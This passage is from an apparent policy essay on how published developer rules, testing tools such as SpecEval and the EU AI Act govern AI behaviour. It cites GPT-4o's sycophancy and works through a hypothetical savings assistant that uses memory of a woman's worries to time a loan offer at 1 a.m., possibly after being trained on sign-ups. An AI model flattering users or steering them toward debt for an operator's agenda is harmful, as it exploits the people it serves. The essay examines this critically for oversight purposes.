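The effect of developers' rules depends on how well models are trained and tested to follow them. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' published rules, notes that the Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always follow its constitution and promises to report departures, for example in its models' system cards. Outsiders can test a model's replies, as *SpecEval* does, but they can't impose fines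 or see the conversations where rare failures would appear.

### The savings assistant under the Model Spec

Suppose the savings assistant runs on an OpenAI model. In variant B, a model that used its memory of the woman's worries to time a loan offer would be steering her to serve somebody else's agenda, and accurate figures wouldn't excuse that. If she had told it at breakfast that she wanted no new debt, the passage on reflection suggests that it should remind her. The notice in variant C is a step towards that, but a model that really supported her choice would probably suggest that she look at the loan again in the morning.

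But the operator might use ordinary scheduling software to choose the hour and have the model only write an honest description of the loan. In that case, none of the model's replies would break the Spec. The same is true of variant D if the optimiser is a separate program. If the operator had trained the model on sign-ups, the model could violate the Spec without its wording showing it, and a tester would have to compare what it offers at different hours. The AI Act applies to the operator whichever component chose 1 a.m., but only if the loan is likely to do significant harm. The Model Spec doesn't require likely harm, but it governs only the model.
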